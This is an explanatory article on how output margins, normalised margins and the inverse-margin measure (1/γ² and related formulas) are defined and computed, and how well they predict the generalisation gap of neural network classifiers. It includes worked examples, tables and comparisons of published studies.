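# Classification margins and the inverse-margin measure as predictors of generalisation

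## Classifiers, generalisation and complexity measures

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network learns to do this from labelled examples, but its users mostly care how often it errs on new inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for a number that can be computed from the trained network and its training examples alone, and that rises and falls with the difference between the error rates on new inputs and on the training examples. One candidate is the inverse of the margin, where the margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

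### Logits, loss and optimizers

CIFAR-10, an image benchmark common in this research, contains 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. A network for this task takes in a picture's pixel values, passes them through several layers of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs one number for each class. These outputs, called logits, are raw scores that have not been converted to probabilities. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

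Training needs a way to grade the logits. Counting errors will not do, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves every prediction as it was, and the count then gives no hint of which way to move. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. Write z_k for the logit of class k and y for the right class. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class:

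loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j) )

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, that class has probability 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep pushing the logits apart long after every prediction is correct.

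With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the classifier needs only one output ŷ, and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−yŷ)). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, divide this loss by log 2, which makes its average an upper bound on the fraction of examples misclassified.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for each step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. An optimizer is the rule that uses these estimates to update the weights. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

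SGD with momentum keeps a velocity v alongside the weights w. Each step computes v ← μv − ηg and then w ← w + v, where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and μ is the fraction of the old velocity that is kept. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* that velocity builds up in directions where the loss keeps falling from step to step. They credit the method to Polyak in 1964.

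The Adam optimizer (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average u of each weight's gradient and a running average s of its squared gradient, and corrects both for having started at zero. It then moves the weight by −α·u/(√s + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant hardly changes this step, because the constant cancels in the ratio, so α (0.001 by default) roughly caps how far any weight moves in one step.

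### Training error, test error and the generalisation gap

Training error is the fraction of training examples that a network misclassifies. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) count an example as an error unless the logit of the correct class exceeds all the others, so a tie is an error. Users want to know the probability that the network will misclassify a new example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute this directly because the distribution is unknown. The standard estimate is test error, the fraction of labelled examples kept out of training that the network misclassifies. This estimate is good. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could bound the true error of their networks at only half a percentage point above the observed error.

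The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data. Suppose network A misclassifies 500 of its 50,000 training images (1%) and 800 of 10,000 test images (8%), a gap of 7 percentage points. Network B misclassifies 5,000 training images (10%) and 1,200 test images (12%), a gap of 2 points. B has the smaller gap but is the worse classifier because its test error is higher. The gap measures only how much the training error understates the error on unseen data, so even a network that guesses at random has almost no gap.

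Some writers use "generalisation error" for the gap between training error and error on unseen data, and others for the error on unseen data itself. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, take the absolute value of the gap. This rarely matters for networks, since their training error is almost always the lower one. All these definitions assume that training and new examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

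### Interpolation and the random-label experiment

A network interpolates when it classifies every training example correctly. Its training error is then zero, so its generalisation gap equals its error on unseen data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, define the start of interpolation as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. When they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing, it reached this point after about 27 epochs using SGD with momentum and about 114 using Adam at the same learning rate.

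In classical statistics, a perfect fit to the training set is a warning sign, because a family of functions flexible enough to fit anything can fit well without having found a real pattern. The standard measure of flexibility for two-class problems is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible labelling. Dziugaite and Roy note that for neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of weights. A guarantee based on the VC dimension therefore rules out no error rate unless there are at least as many training examples as weights, and modern image networks have far more weights than examples.

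Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether large networks trained on real data behave like small ones. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog" and a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They did not change the networks, the optimizer or its settings. The results below come from runs without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). "Inception" and "Alexnet" are scaled-down versions of well-known image networks, and the last network is a plain one with three hidden layers of 512 units.

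| Network | Weights | Labels | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 0.00% | 14.25% | 14.25 |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 0.00% | 90.22% | 90.22 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | true | 0.00% | 23.93% | 23.93 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | random | 0.18% | 90.14% | 89.96 |
| Plain network | 1,735,178 | true | 0.00% | 47.61% | 47.61 |
| Plain network | 1,735,178 | random | 0.00% | 89.52% | 89.52 |

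The runs in the two Inception rows have the same number of weights and the same training error, but their generalisation gaps differ by 76 points. Any explanation based only on the architecture would predict the same gap for both. Parameter count is a poor predictor even among networks trained on true labels. The plain network has about 5% more weights than Inception but more than three times the gap.

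The random labels were easy to fit, and training on them took longer by only a small constant factor. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on randomly labelled ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can in principle fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their proof projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and sorts them. Each input gets its own hidden unit, which stays at zero until just before that input's position and then rises in a straight line. The leftmost input activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved one at a time to match any labels. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the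 number in the small Inception network.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical account still fails when it considers only the functions that SGD reaches, rather than all those the network could represent. If the reachable functions were simple in the classical sense, the gap between training and test error would have to be small on random labels too. Test error on random labels cannot beat chance, so training error would have to be high, but it was near zero. The classical account also fails when explicit regularisation is included. Adding weight decay and random cropping to Inception on true labels improved test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and Inception could still fit random labels with weight decay, though Alexnet could not.

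Parameter count is an unreliable proxy for flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. They also note that label noise limits what any theorem about the generalisation gap could guarantee for interpolating networks. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs 10% of the time, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 points, however much data it trains on.

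A theory could still explain why networks generalise when they do, but it has to be based on more than the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists what could be added: margins, norms of the weights, compression, priors, the geometry of the data, or the bias of the training algorithm.

### Bounds and measures

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on test error in terms of quantities measurable on the training set, and that holds with a stated probability over the draw of that set. The limit is usually the training error plus a complexity penalty that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the penalty is so large that the limit exceeds 100%, the bound is called "vacuous" because it is true but rules out no possible test error. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues judged almost all existing bounds to be vacuous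 on the deep learning tasks of the day.

Dziugaite and Roy had already produced an exception. They trained a network with 471,000 weights to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. The best known upper bound on its VC dimension is 26 million, which is too large to give a useful bound on test error with that many images. They instead added random noise to the trained weights and used a bound that grows with the statistical distance between the resulting distribution of weights and one fixed in advance, centred on the network's random starting weights. That distance was 5,144. With 55,000 examples and a training error of 2.8% for the noisy network, this gave a proven upper bound of 16.1% on its test error, which was measured at 3.4%.

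That is loose by a factor of nearly five, but tossing a coin would give 50%, so the bound shows that the network learned something. With random labels the distance rose to 201,131 and the bound exceeded 100%, as it should. The VC figure was 26 million in both cases, but the distance differed because it depends on the weights that training reached. The guarantee covers the noisy network and not the original one.

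Bounds have since become much tighter. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved an upper bound of 12.4% on the error of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, whose test error was 4.3%. This time the bound applies to the ordinary network, without noise. The method requires training five further networks, each without a fifth of the training images, and checking predictions on the images left out. It also needs unlabelled test inputs. They acknowledge that this is closer to using a test set than to a theory of capacity. The method does not always give a useful bound. For a plain fully connected network on the same images, the bound was 95.5% and the test error was 44.6%.

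A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data that is meant to rise with the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues allow it to depend on the network, the optimizer and the training data, but not on held-out examples. It need not be a percentage, and nobody has to prove anything about it. If three networks have gaps of 3, 5 and 12 points, values of 40, 900 and 7,000 are good enough, because they rank the networks in the right order.

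A vacuous bound can therefore still be a good measure, and a valid bound can be a poor one. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) cites published bounds that grow with the training set, while the actual generalisation gap shrinks. Those theorems are correct but rank networks in the wrong order. Zhang and Louis treat "bound" and "measure" as interchangeable, arguing that the two differ mainly in whether they carry a formal guarantee. The distinction matters here because a bound needs a proof, while a measure needs to be right about many networks. This is why researchers have trained thousands of networks to compare measures.

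### Why not just use a test set?

For someone with one network and plenty of labelled data, a test set is a better tool than a complexity measure because it gives the error directly, to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Testing on held-out data uses up labelled examples. The network cannot learn from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, for example. This loss of training data matters most where labels are scarce. Test accuracy also becomes less reliable once people use it to make choices. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone who uses it to decide when to stop training needs another, untouched test set to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's accuracy. A reliable complexity measure would let people compare candidate networks on the training data alone.

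The stronger reason is that testing doesn't explain why one Inception network errs on 14% of new images and the other on 90%. Dziugaite and colleagues describe two extremes. An estimate from held-out data is precise but depends on every detail of one particular network. An explanation based on VC dimension ignores almost all the details and wrongly predicts what happens when a network gets wider or deeper. They argue that a satisfactory theory must fall between these extremes, using some properties of the data or the training algorithm and giving up some precision in return.

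## The margin of a prediction and how it is normalised

The margin of a prediction measures how strongly a network's output favours the correct class over the others. Two networks that both classify every training example correctly can still have different margins. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, a network has a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The margin of an example x with label y is y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, so an output of 0.3 on an example labelled −1 gives a margin of −0.3.

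With more than two classes, the output margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit:

m(x) = z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a margin of 2 if the first class is correct and −2 if the second is. The margin is zero if the correct class's logit ties with the largest of the others. For a network with two logits, the two definitions agree when f(x) is the difference between the logits.

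The margin bounds the cross-entropy loss on an example above and below. With K classes, the loss is at least log(1 + exp(−m)) and at most log(1 + (K−1)·exp(−m)). The loss equals the upper bound when all the wrong classes score equally. With ten classes and a margin of 5, the loss lies between 0.007 and 0.059. A very low loss therefore requires a large margin.

### Scores and distances

The output margin is a difference between scores. In the older theory of linear classifiers, "margin" can mean either the functional margin, which is the score y·f(x), or the geometric margin, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

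A linear classifier f(x) = w·x with weights w = (3, 4) gives the input x = (1, 1), labelled +1, a functional margin of 3 + 4 = 7. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. The shortest path to it from x runs directly opposite to w, and each unit of distance along that path lowers the score by the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The geometric margin is therefore 7/5 = 1.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.16, −0.12).

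Doubling the weights to (6, 8) doubles the functional margin to 14, but it also doubles the length of w to 10. The boundary is the same line, and the distance is still 1.4.

For linear classifiers, dividing the score by the weight norm gives the input's exact distance from the decision boundary. The support vector machine, the classic large-margin method, relies on this. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) describes two equivalent ways to train one, either by minimising the weight norm at a fixed functional margin or by maximising the margin at a fixed weight norm.

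If every training point's geometric margin, its distance from the boundary, is at least γ, then no change smaller than γ to a training input can flip its prediction, as Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*. An output margin of 7 gives no such guarantee on its own. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) complain in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that researchers use "margin" interchangeably for the output margin, the distance in input space, and the distance in the feature space of a hidden layer.

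### The distance to a network's boundary

Running a network once on x gives its output margin exactly. The distance to its boundary is much harder to get. It is the length of the smallest change δ that makes the correct class y tie with some other class j:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to z_y(x + δ) = z_j(x + δ)

For a linear classifier, the points that satisfy this condition form a flat surface, and the calculation above gives the distance to it. A network's boundary is curved and lies in a space with one dimension per pixel value, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A search can find a point on this boundary but cannot easily rule out a closer one, so the point it finds gives only an upper limit on the distance.

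Such searches also take a lot of computation. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, ran one for each of the nine wrong classes on 10,000 training images per network. They ran 8.9 million searches for each of two image benchmarks, spread over 240 processor cores. They accepted a point as lying on the boundary when the two classes' logits differed by no more than 0.001.

Elsayed and colleagues use a shortcut. They replace each logit by its tangent at x, which turns the bent boundary into a flat one. A move of δ then changes the lead of y over j by δ·(∇z_y − ∇z_j), where the gradients are slopes with respect to the input rather than the weights. The argument from the linear case now applies, and it gives the first-order approximation:

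distance ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

For the linear classifier above, the gradient of the score is w, so the formula gives 7/5 again. The formula also works for other measures of distance if the norm in the denominator changes to match. For example, if distance means the largest change to any one pixel value, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The runner-up class does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the score for y exceeds the runner-up's by 2 and another class's by 3, and the gradients of these differences have norms 4 and 10. The boundary with the runner-up is then about 0.5 away, and the other is about 0.3 away. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, use only the runner-up, which saves computation but risks missing a nearer boundary.

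The approximation fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. If y leads by 2 and the lead at first falls by 4 per unit of distance, the formula gives a distance of 0.5. But if the slope drops to 0.5 after a quarter of a unit, the lead is still 1 at that point and takes another two units to reach zero, so the boundary in that direction is 2.25 away. Theunissen and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that the approximation probably underestimates the true distance by a lot. An algorithm called DeepFool reduces the error by repeatedly moving towards the estimated boundary, recomputing the gradients and estimating again. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses it to measure margins because it tends to find particularly small changes that flip a prediction.

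### Why a raw margin needs a scale

Most image networks use the ReLU function between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(c·t) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c. If all the weights double in a ReLU network with no biases (constants added to a unit's input), the outputs of the first layer double. The second layer's inputs and weights have both doubled, so its outputs are four times as large. After L layers, the logits are 2^L times as large.

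Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its outputs by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Scaling the weights by c therefore multiplies every output margin by c^L without changing any prediction. In a three-layer network, doubling the weights turns a margin of 2 into 16. In a ten-layer network, increasing the weights by 10% multiplies every margin by about 2.6.

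*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that multiplying only the top layer's weights by a constant can make the margin arbitrarily large. This rules out any theorem of the form "a training margin above 5 guarantees low test error". If a network had memorised random labels, its top layer could be scaled up until every training margin passed 5, and it would still do no better than chance on new images.

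Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, showed that normalising the margin matters for unmodified networks. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones, using plain SGD without weight decay or normalisation layers. The raw output margins of the two networks had similar distributions. After they divided the margins by a scale computed from the weights and the inputs, the random-label margins were clearly closer to zero.

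Scaling all the weights by c doesn't change the distance in input space, because it multiplies both the logit difference and its gradient by c^L, and the factors cancel. Distances measured at a hidden layer do change, because the features grow with the weights.

### Comparing the normalisers

A normalised margin is a margin divided by a measure of the network's scale. Farhang and colleagues set out the basic requirement that this measure grows by a factor of c^L, as the margin does, when all the weights are multiplied by c. It should also be proportional to the size of the input, because doubling every pixel value doubles the logits of a network without biases. Many quantities meet these conditions, but they respond differently to changes in the weights that leave every logit the same.

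Lyu and Li divide the smallest output margin by ‖w‖^L, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Bartlett and colleagues use the product of the layers' spectral norms, multiplied by a correction factor from their theorem. Jiang and colleagues (2018) normalise distances at a layer rather than output margins. They compute the variance of each feature over the training set, add up the variances, and divide the distance by the square root of the sum.

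The table shows what happens to each normalised margin under three changes to the weights, none of which alters a prediction.

| Normaliser | All weights × c | One ReLU layer × a, next layer ÷ a | Weights feeding batch normalisation × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight norm to the power L | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Product of layer spectral norms | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Feature variance at a layer | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

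#### Multiplying one layer and dividing the next

If one ReLU layer's weights are multiplied by a positive factor a, so are its outputs, and dividing the next layer's weights by a cancels the change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) notes that this gives infinitely many sets of weights for the same function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) extends the rescaling to networks with biases, where the first layer's biases must also be multiplied by a.

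The total weight norm fails this test. If two layers each have weight norm 1, then ‖w‖² = 2. Multiplying one layer by a = 10 and dividing the other by 10 changes their norms to 10 and 0.1, which raises ‖w‖² to 100.01. The normalised margin falls fifty-fold although the network computes the same function. Lyu and Li need this normaliser only to follow a single network through training, where nobody rescales layers by hand. To compare different networks, Jiang and colleagues in 2019 also tried a corrected version, which uses the total norm the network would have if its layers were first rescaled to equal norms, and so depends only on the product of the layer norms.

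The product of spectral norms passes the test, because one factor is multiplied by a and another is divided by a. A layer's spectral norm is the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two points further apart. In a two-class network, moving the input by one unit therefore changes the score by at most the product of the spectral norms, so the distance to the boundary is at least the margin divided by this product. With a single layer, this bound is the exact distance, 7/5 in the example above. In deep networks, it can be far below the true distance, because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up.

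Farhang and colleagues also use Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), whose product passes the same test. The choice between the two norms matters when networks differ in size. A 512 × 512 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 22.6, so over three such layers the two products differ by a factor of more than 11,000. Farhang and colleagues therefore multiply by the square root of each layer's width, which keeps the Frobenius version near one for weights of standard size.

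Feature variance works as a normaliser because multiplying a layer by a constant *a* scales both its features and the distances between them by *a*. This works only for distances measured at that layer. Dividing an output margin by feature variance would fail, because the output margin does not change when the features grow.

None of the three normalisers passes a finer version of the test, which rescales a single hidden unit. Suppose the first layer is the 2×2 identity matrix and the second has weights (1, 1), so the product of the spectral norms is 1.41. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 10.05. A measure called the path norm passes the test. It multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output and adds up the results, so the 10 and the 1/10 are always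 on the same route and cancel.

#### Weights that feed a normalisation layer

A batch normalisation layer takes each unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a unit's incoming weights grow tenfold, so do the mean and the standard deviation. The output therefore stays the same, and the next layer needs no compensating change, unlike in the previous test. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) calls weights with this property scale-invariant.

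Both weight-based normalisers are unreliable when a normalisation layer follows a weight layer. Multiplying the weights of that layer by 10 multiplies the product of spectral norms by 10, so the normalised margin falls to a tenth of its value even though the network's predictions are unchanged. Normalising by feature variance avoids this problem. Features taken after the normalisation layer do not change, and features taken before it grow by the same factor as the distances, so the normalised margin stays the same in both cases.

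As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues in 2019 removed batch normalisation from the trained network before computing any measure. A trained network normalises with stored averages, so each normalisation step is a fixed multiplication and addition, which they merged into the preceding layer. The merged weights are the original weights times the learned scale, divided by the stored standard deviation. Multiplying the original weights by 10 also multiplies that standard deviation by 10, so the merged weights do not change. After merging, the product of spectral norms passes both tests, but the total weight norm still fails the first.

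Instead of merging the batch-normalisation layers, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the convolutional weights and uses the norms of the batch-normalisation layers' own parameters and of the last layer. The resulting margin correctly does not depend on the scale of the convolutional weights. However, *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* shows that in ReLU networks the scale and shift parameters of an inner batch-normalisation layer are also scale-invariant when taken together, because the next normalisation layer cancels any change in their scale. Multiplying both by 10 would therefore shrink this normalised margin tenfold without changing any prediction. Merging avoids the problem because the same change makes one layer 10 times larger and the next 10 times smaller.

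Merging does not work for layer normalisation, the kind common in language models, because its averages differ for every input. Its invariance is also weaker. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) notes that it holds only if the layer's whole weight matrix is scaled by a single factor, whereas batch normalisation allows a separate factor for each unit. Even this weaker invariance is only approximate in practice. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the unnormalised last layer among the features that break it.

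### From one example to a training set

A training set of 50,000 images has 50,000 margins, which a complexity measure must condense. Suppose a network fits ten training examples with output margins of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.8, 4.4 and 9.0. The example with margin 3.0 is then mislabelled, and the network still fits it, but with a margin of only 0.1. Next, the example with margin 3.2 is also mislabelled, and the network fits it with a margin of 0.2. For simplicity, the other margins stay the same.

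| Summary | All labels right | One wrong label | Two wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10th percentile | 2.18 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Median | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.31 | 3.01 |

The toy set's small margins for wrong labels are realistic. Theunissen and colleagues measured distances in input space and found that mislabelled training examples were much closer to the boundary than correctly labelled ones, even in large networks that fitted both. They suggest this is because a mislabelled picture is close to correctly labelled pictures of its true class. The correctly labelled examples also had smaller margins than in networks trained on clean data, an effect the toy set does not reproduce.

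Lyu and Li define the margin of a dataset as the minimum margin over its examples, which is the natural quantity in theory. However, the assessment of a whole network then depends on the single example with the smallest margin, and one wrong label cuts the minimum by a factor of 20.

The 10th percentile falls by only 17% with one wrong label but collapses with two, because wrong labels then make up more than a tenth of the set. (The table interpolates between neighbouring values, as statistical software usually does. Some definitions take the lowest of ten values instead, but with 50,000 examples the difference is negligible.) The same limit applies to real data. Some networks in the 2018 paper by Jiang and colleagues were trained with 20% of their labels corrupted, and their 10th percentile probably lies among the margins of the mislabelled examples.

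The mean changes little when labels are wrong, but it is sensitive to very large margins. Doubling the largest margin in the toy set from 9 to 18 raises the mean by 0.9 and does not change the other three summaries, although that example was already safely classified. Theunissen and colleagues found long tails of very large margins in most of their networks. Banburski and colleagues sort the margins and measure the area under the resulting curve. Without a cutoff, this area is the mean times the number of examples.

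Comparing whole distributions of margins avoids having to choose one number to summarise each. Bartlett and colleagues plot all the normalised margins and check whether one network's distribution lies to the right of another's. If the distributions cross, this comparison doesn't rank the networks. The 2018 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes the distribution at each of four layers with five numbers, including the median and the quartiles, and uses a regression to predict the generalisation gap from these 20 numbers. The regression must first be fitted to other trained networks whose gaps are already known.

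The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues considered only measures that need a single network. In place of the minimum margin, it used the robust margin γ, which is the 10th percentile of the output margins over the training set. On CIFAR-10 this is roughly the 5,000th smallest of 50,000 margins. γ is negative for any network that misclassifies more than a tenth of its training examples, so it makes sense only for networks that fit their training data well. More than 95% of the networks in the study classified over 99% of their training images correctly.

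## The inverse-margin measure

The inverse-margin measure is a complexity measure based on the reciprocal of the robust margin γ. Theory links large margins to small generalisation gaps, so the measure is designed to grow as the margin shrinks. Published versions differ in whether they square γ and in how they use n, the number of training examples.

### Three published formulas

In their 2019 comparison of some 40 measures, Jiang and colleagues use

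1/γ²

This formula doesn't contain n, which comes in at a later step. They scale the measures μ that come from generalisation bounds so that, with probability 0.99,

error on unseen data ≤ training error + √(μ/n)

With 1/γ² in place of μ, the last term would be 1/(γ√n). The inequality cannot be a theorem for 1/γ², because scaling up the weights would make this term arbitrarily small. The study could leave n out of its comparisons because all its CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the same number of examples.

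Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on 6,250 to 50,000 images, so they could not ignore n. They divide every measure by n and take the square root, which gives

1/√(γ²n), or 1/(γ√n) when γ is positive

The 2019 and 2020 forms are therefore consistent. Zhang and Louis, however, print the measure as proportional to √n/γ, with n in the numerator instead of the denominator. The table shows what each formula gives if γ stays at 5 while the training set grows tenfold.

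| Formula | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/γ² | 0.04 | 0.04 | none |
| 1/(γ√n) | 0.0063 | 0.0020 | falls by a factor of 3.2 |
| √n/γ | 6.3 | 20 | rises by a factor of 3.2 |

The last two differ by a factor of n, so no constant can reconcile them. The printed form is probably a mistake. Zhang and Louis refer readers to the 2020 appendix for exact constants, and all the other measures with explicit formulas in their list have n in the denominator, including one that also contains γ. Their plots also suggest a mistake, because the inverse margin mostly falls as the training set grows, and √n/γ could fall only if γ more than tripled with every tenfold increase in n.

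The slip does not affect comparisons between networks trained on the same number of examples, n, because any factor of n is then the same for all of them. It would affect learning curves, which plot a measure against n.

Because of the factor of √n, a correct prediction about training-set size is weak evidence that margins matter. The generalisation gap usually shrinks with more data. At fixed γ, the 2020 form falls by a factor of 2.8 between 6,250 and 50,000 images, so it predicts the right direction unless γ shrinks by more than that. But 1/√n alone, without the margin, would also predict the right direction.

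Squaring γ does not change how the measure ranks networks with positive margins, but it doubles every difference on a logarithmic scale. If one network has γ = 5 and another has γ = 10, their values of 1/γ differ by a factor of 2 and their values of 1/γ² by a factor of 4. Stability scores based on logarithms are therefore twice as large for 1/γ² as for 1/γ.

### Computing the measure

The computation needs only the trained network and its training set:

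1. Run every training example through the network once, with dropout (the random silencing of units during training) switched off. For CIFAR-10 this gives 50,000 rows of ten logits.
2. Compute the output margin from each row.
3. Sort the margins and take the 10th percentile, which is γ.
4. Compute 1/γ² or 1/(γ√n), depending on the version.

The inverse-margin measure takes less computation than many rival measures. The sharpness measures in the 2019 study, for example, require searching for the largest perturbation of the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. Both studies merge batch-normalisation layers into the weights before computing any measure, but this does not change the logits, so it does not affect γ.

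The inversion magnifies differences between small margins. The ten-example set in the previous section had a 10th percentile of 2.18 with correct labels, 1.81 with one wrong label and 0.19 with two. The corresponding values of 1/γ² are 0.21, 0.31 and 28. From the first case to the last, γ falls by a factor of 11 and the measure rises by a factor of about 130.

### When the margin is near zero

γ is positive only if the network classifies about 90% of its training examples correctly. As γ falls towards zero the measure grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Below zero, its value depends on how the formula treats the sign. The last column of the table shows a version that keeps the sign but does not let the size of γ drop below a small floor ε, here 0.01.

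| γ | 1/γ² | 1/γ | 1/γ with floor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| −0.001 | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | −100 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −5 | 0.04 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Squaring γ discards its sign, so a network that gets a tenth of its training examples wrong by a margin of 5 or more (γ = −5) receives the same value as one that gets nine-tenths of them right by at least 5 (γ = 5). The 2020 formula also squares γ, so it has the same flaw. Keeping the sign creates a different problem, because every network with a negative γ then counts as less complex than every network with a positive one.

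The two large studies avoid this region by excluding networks that fit poorly. Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded those that never reached it, fewer than 5%. Dziugaite and colleagues used the same threshold and also required more than 99% training accuracy. These two conditions removed 300 of their 10,000 runs.

Studies that keep poorly fitted networks need another rule. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) test whether measures predict accuracy losses on blurred or otherwise degraded images. They train every network for 100 epochs, whatever loss it reaches, and use the floored version with the sign. The floor prevents infinite values but leaves the jump from a large positive value to a large negative one. Their main analysis of model selection keeps only runs with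 a loss of at most 0.01, a threshold they did not fix in advance.

In *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026), the 10th-percentile margin is exactly zero, and its inverse infinite, whenever a model misclassifies more than 10% of its training points. This happened in 9,279 of 19,440 runs (47.7%). The 25th percentile was zero in 5.9% of runs and the median in none, so the main results use the median. However, lower percentiles gave stronger results for every margin-based measure.

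Setting the value to infinity at least ranks poorly fitted networks above all the others, but this order may be wrong too, because a network with a high training error can have a small generalisation gap, as network B did in the opening section. Ranking does not require the inversion, since −γ orders networks with positive margins exactly as 1/γ does and has no discontinuity at zero.

### What a low training loss guarantees

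A network that reaches a loss of 0.01 is safely away from the troublesome region. To see why, start with a single example. With two classes, solving the loss formula for the margin m gives

m = −log(exp(loss) − 1)

so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of 4.6. With ten classes, the margin at the same loss lies between 4.6 and 4.6 + log 9 = 6.8, and it reaches 6.8 when all nine wrong logits are equal. When the loss is small, dividing it by ten adds only about 2.3 to the margin.

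The stopping rule, however, applies to the mean loss over the training set, while γ depends on the harder examples. If at least a tenth of the examples had losses above 0.1, the mean would exceed 0.01, since no loss is negative. So when the mean is at most 0.01, fewer than a tenth of the examples have losses above 0.1. The rest have margins of at least −log(exp(0.1) − 1) = 2.25, whatever the number of classes. Therefore γ is at least 2.25, and 1/γ² is at most 0.20.

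The same argument works for any mean loss ℓ below 0.069:

γ ≥ −log(exp(10ℓ) − 1)

| Mean training loss | Smallest possible γ | Largest possible 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
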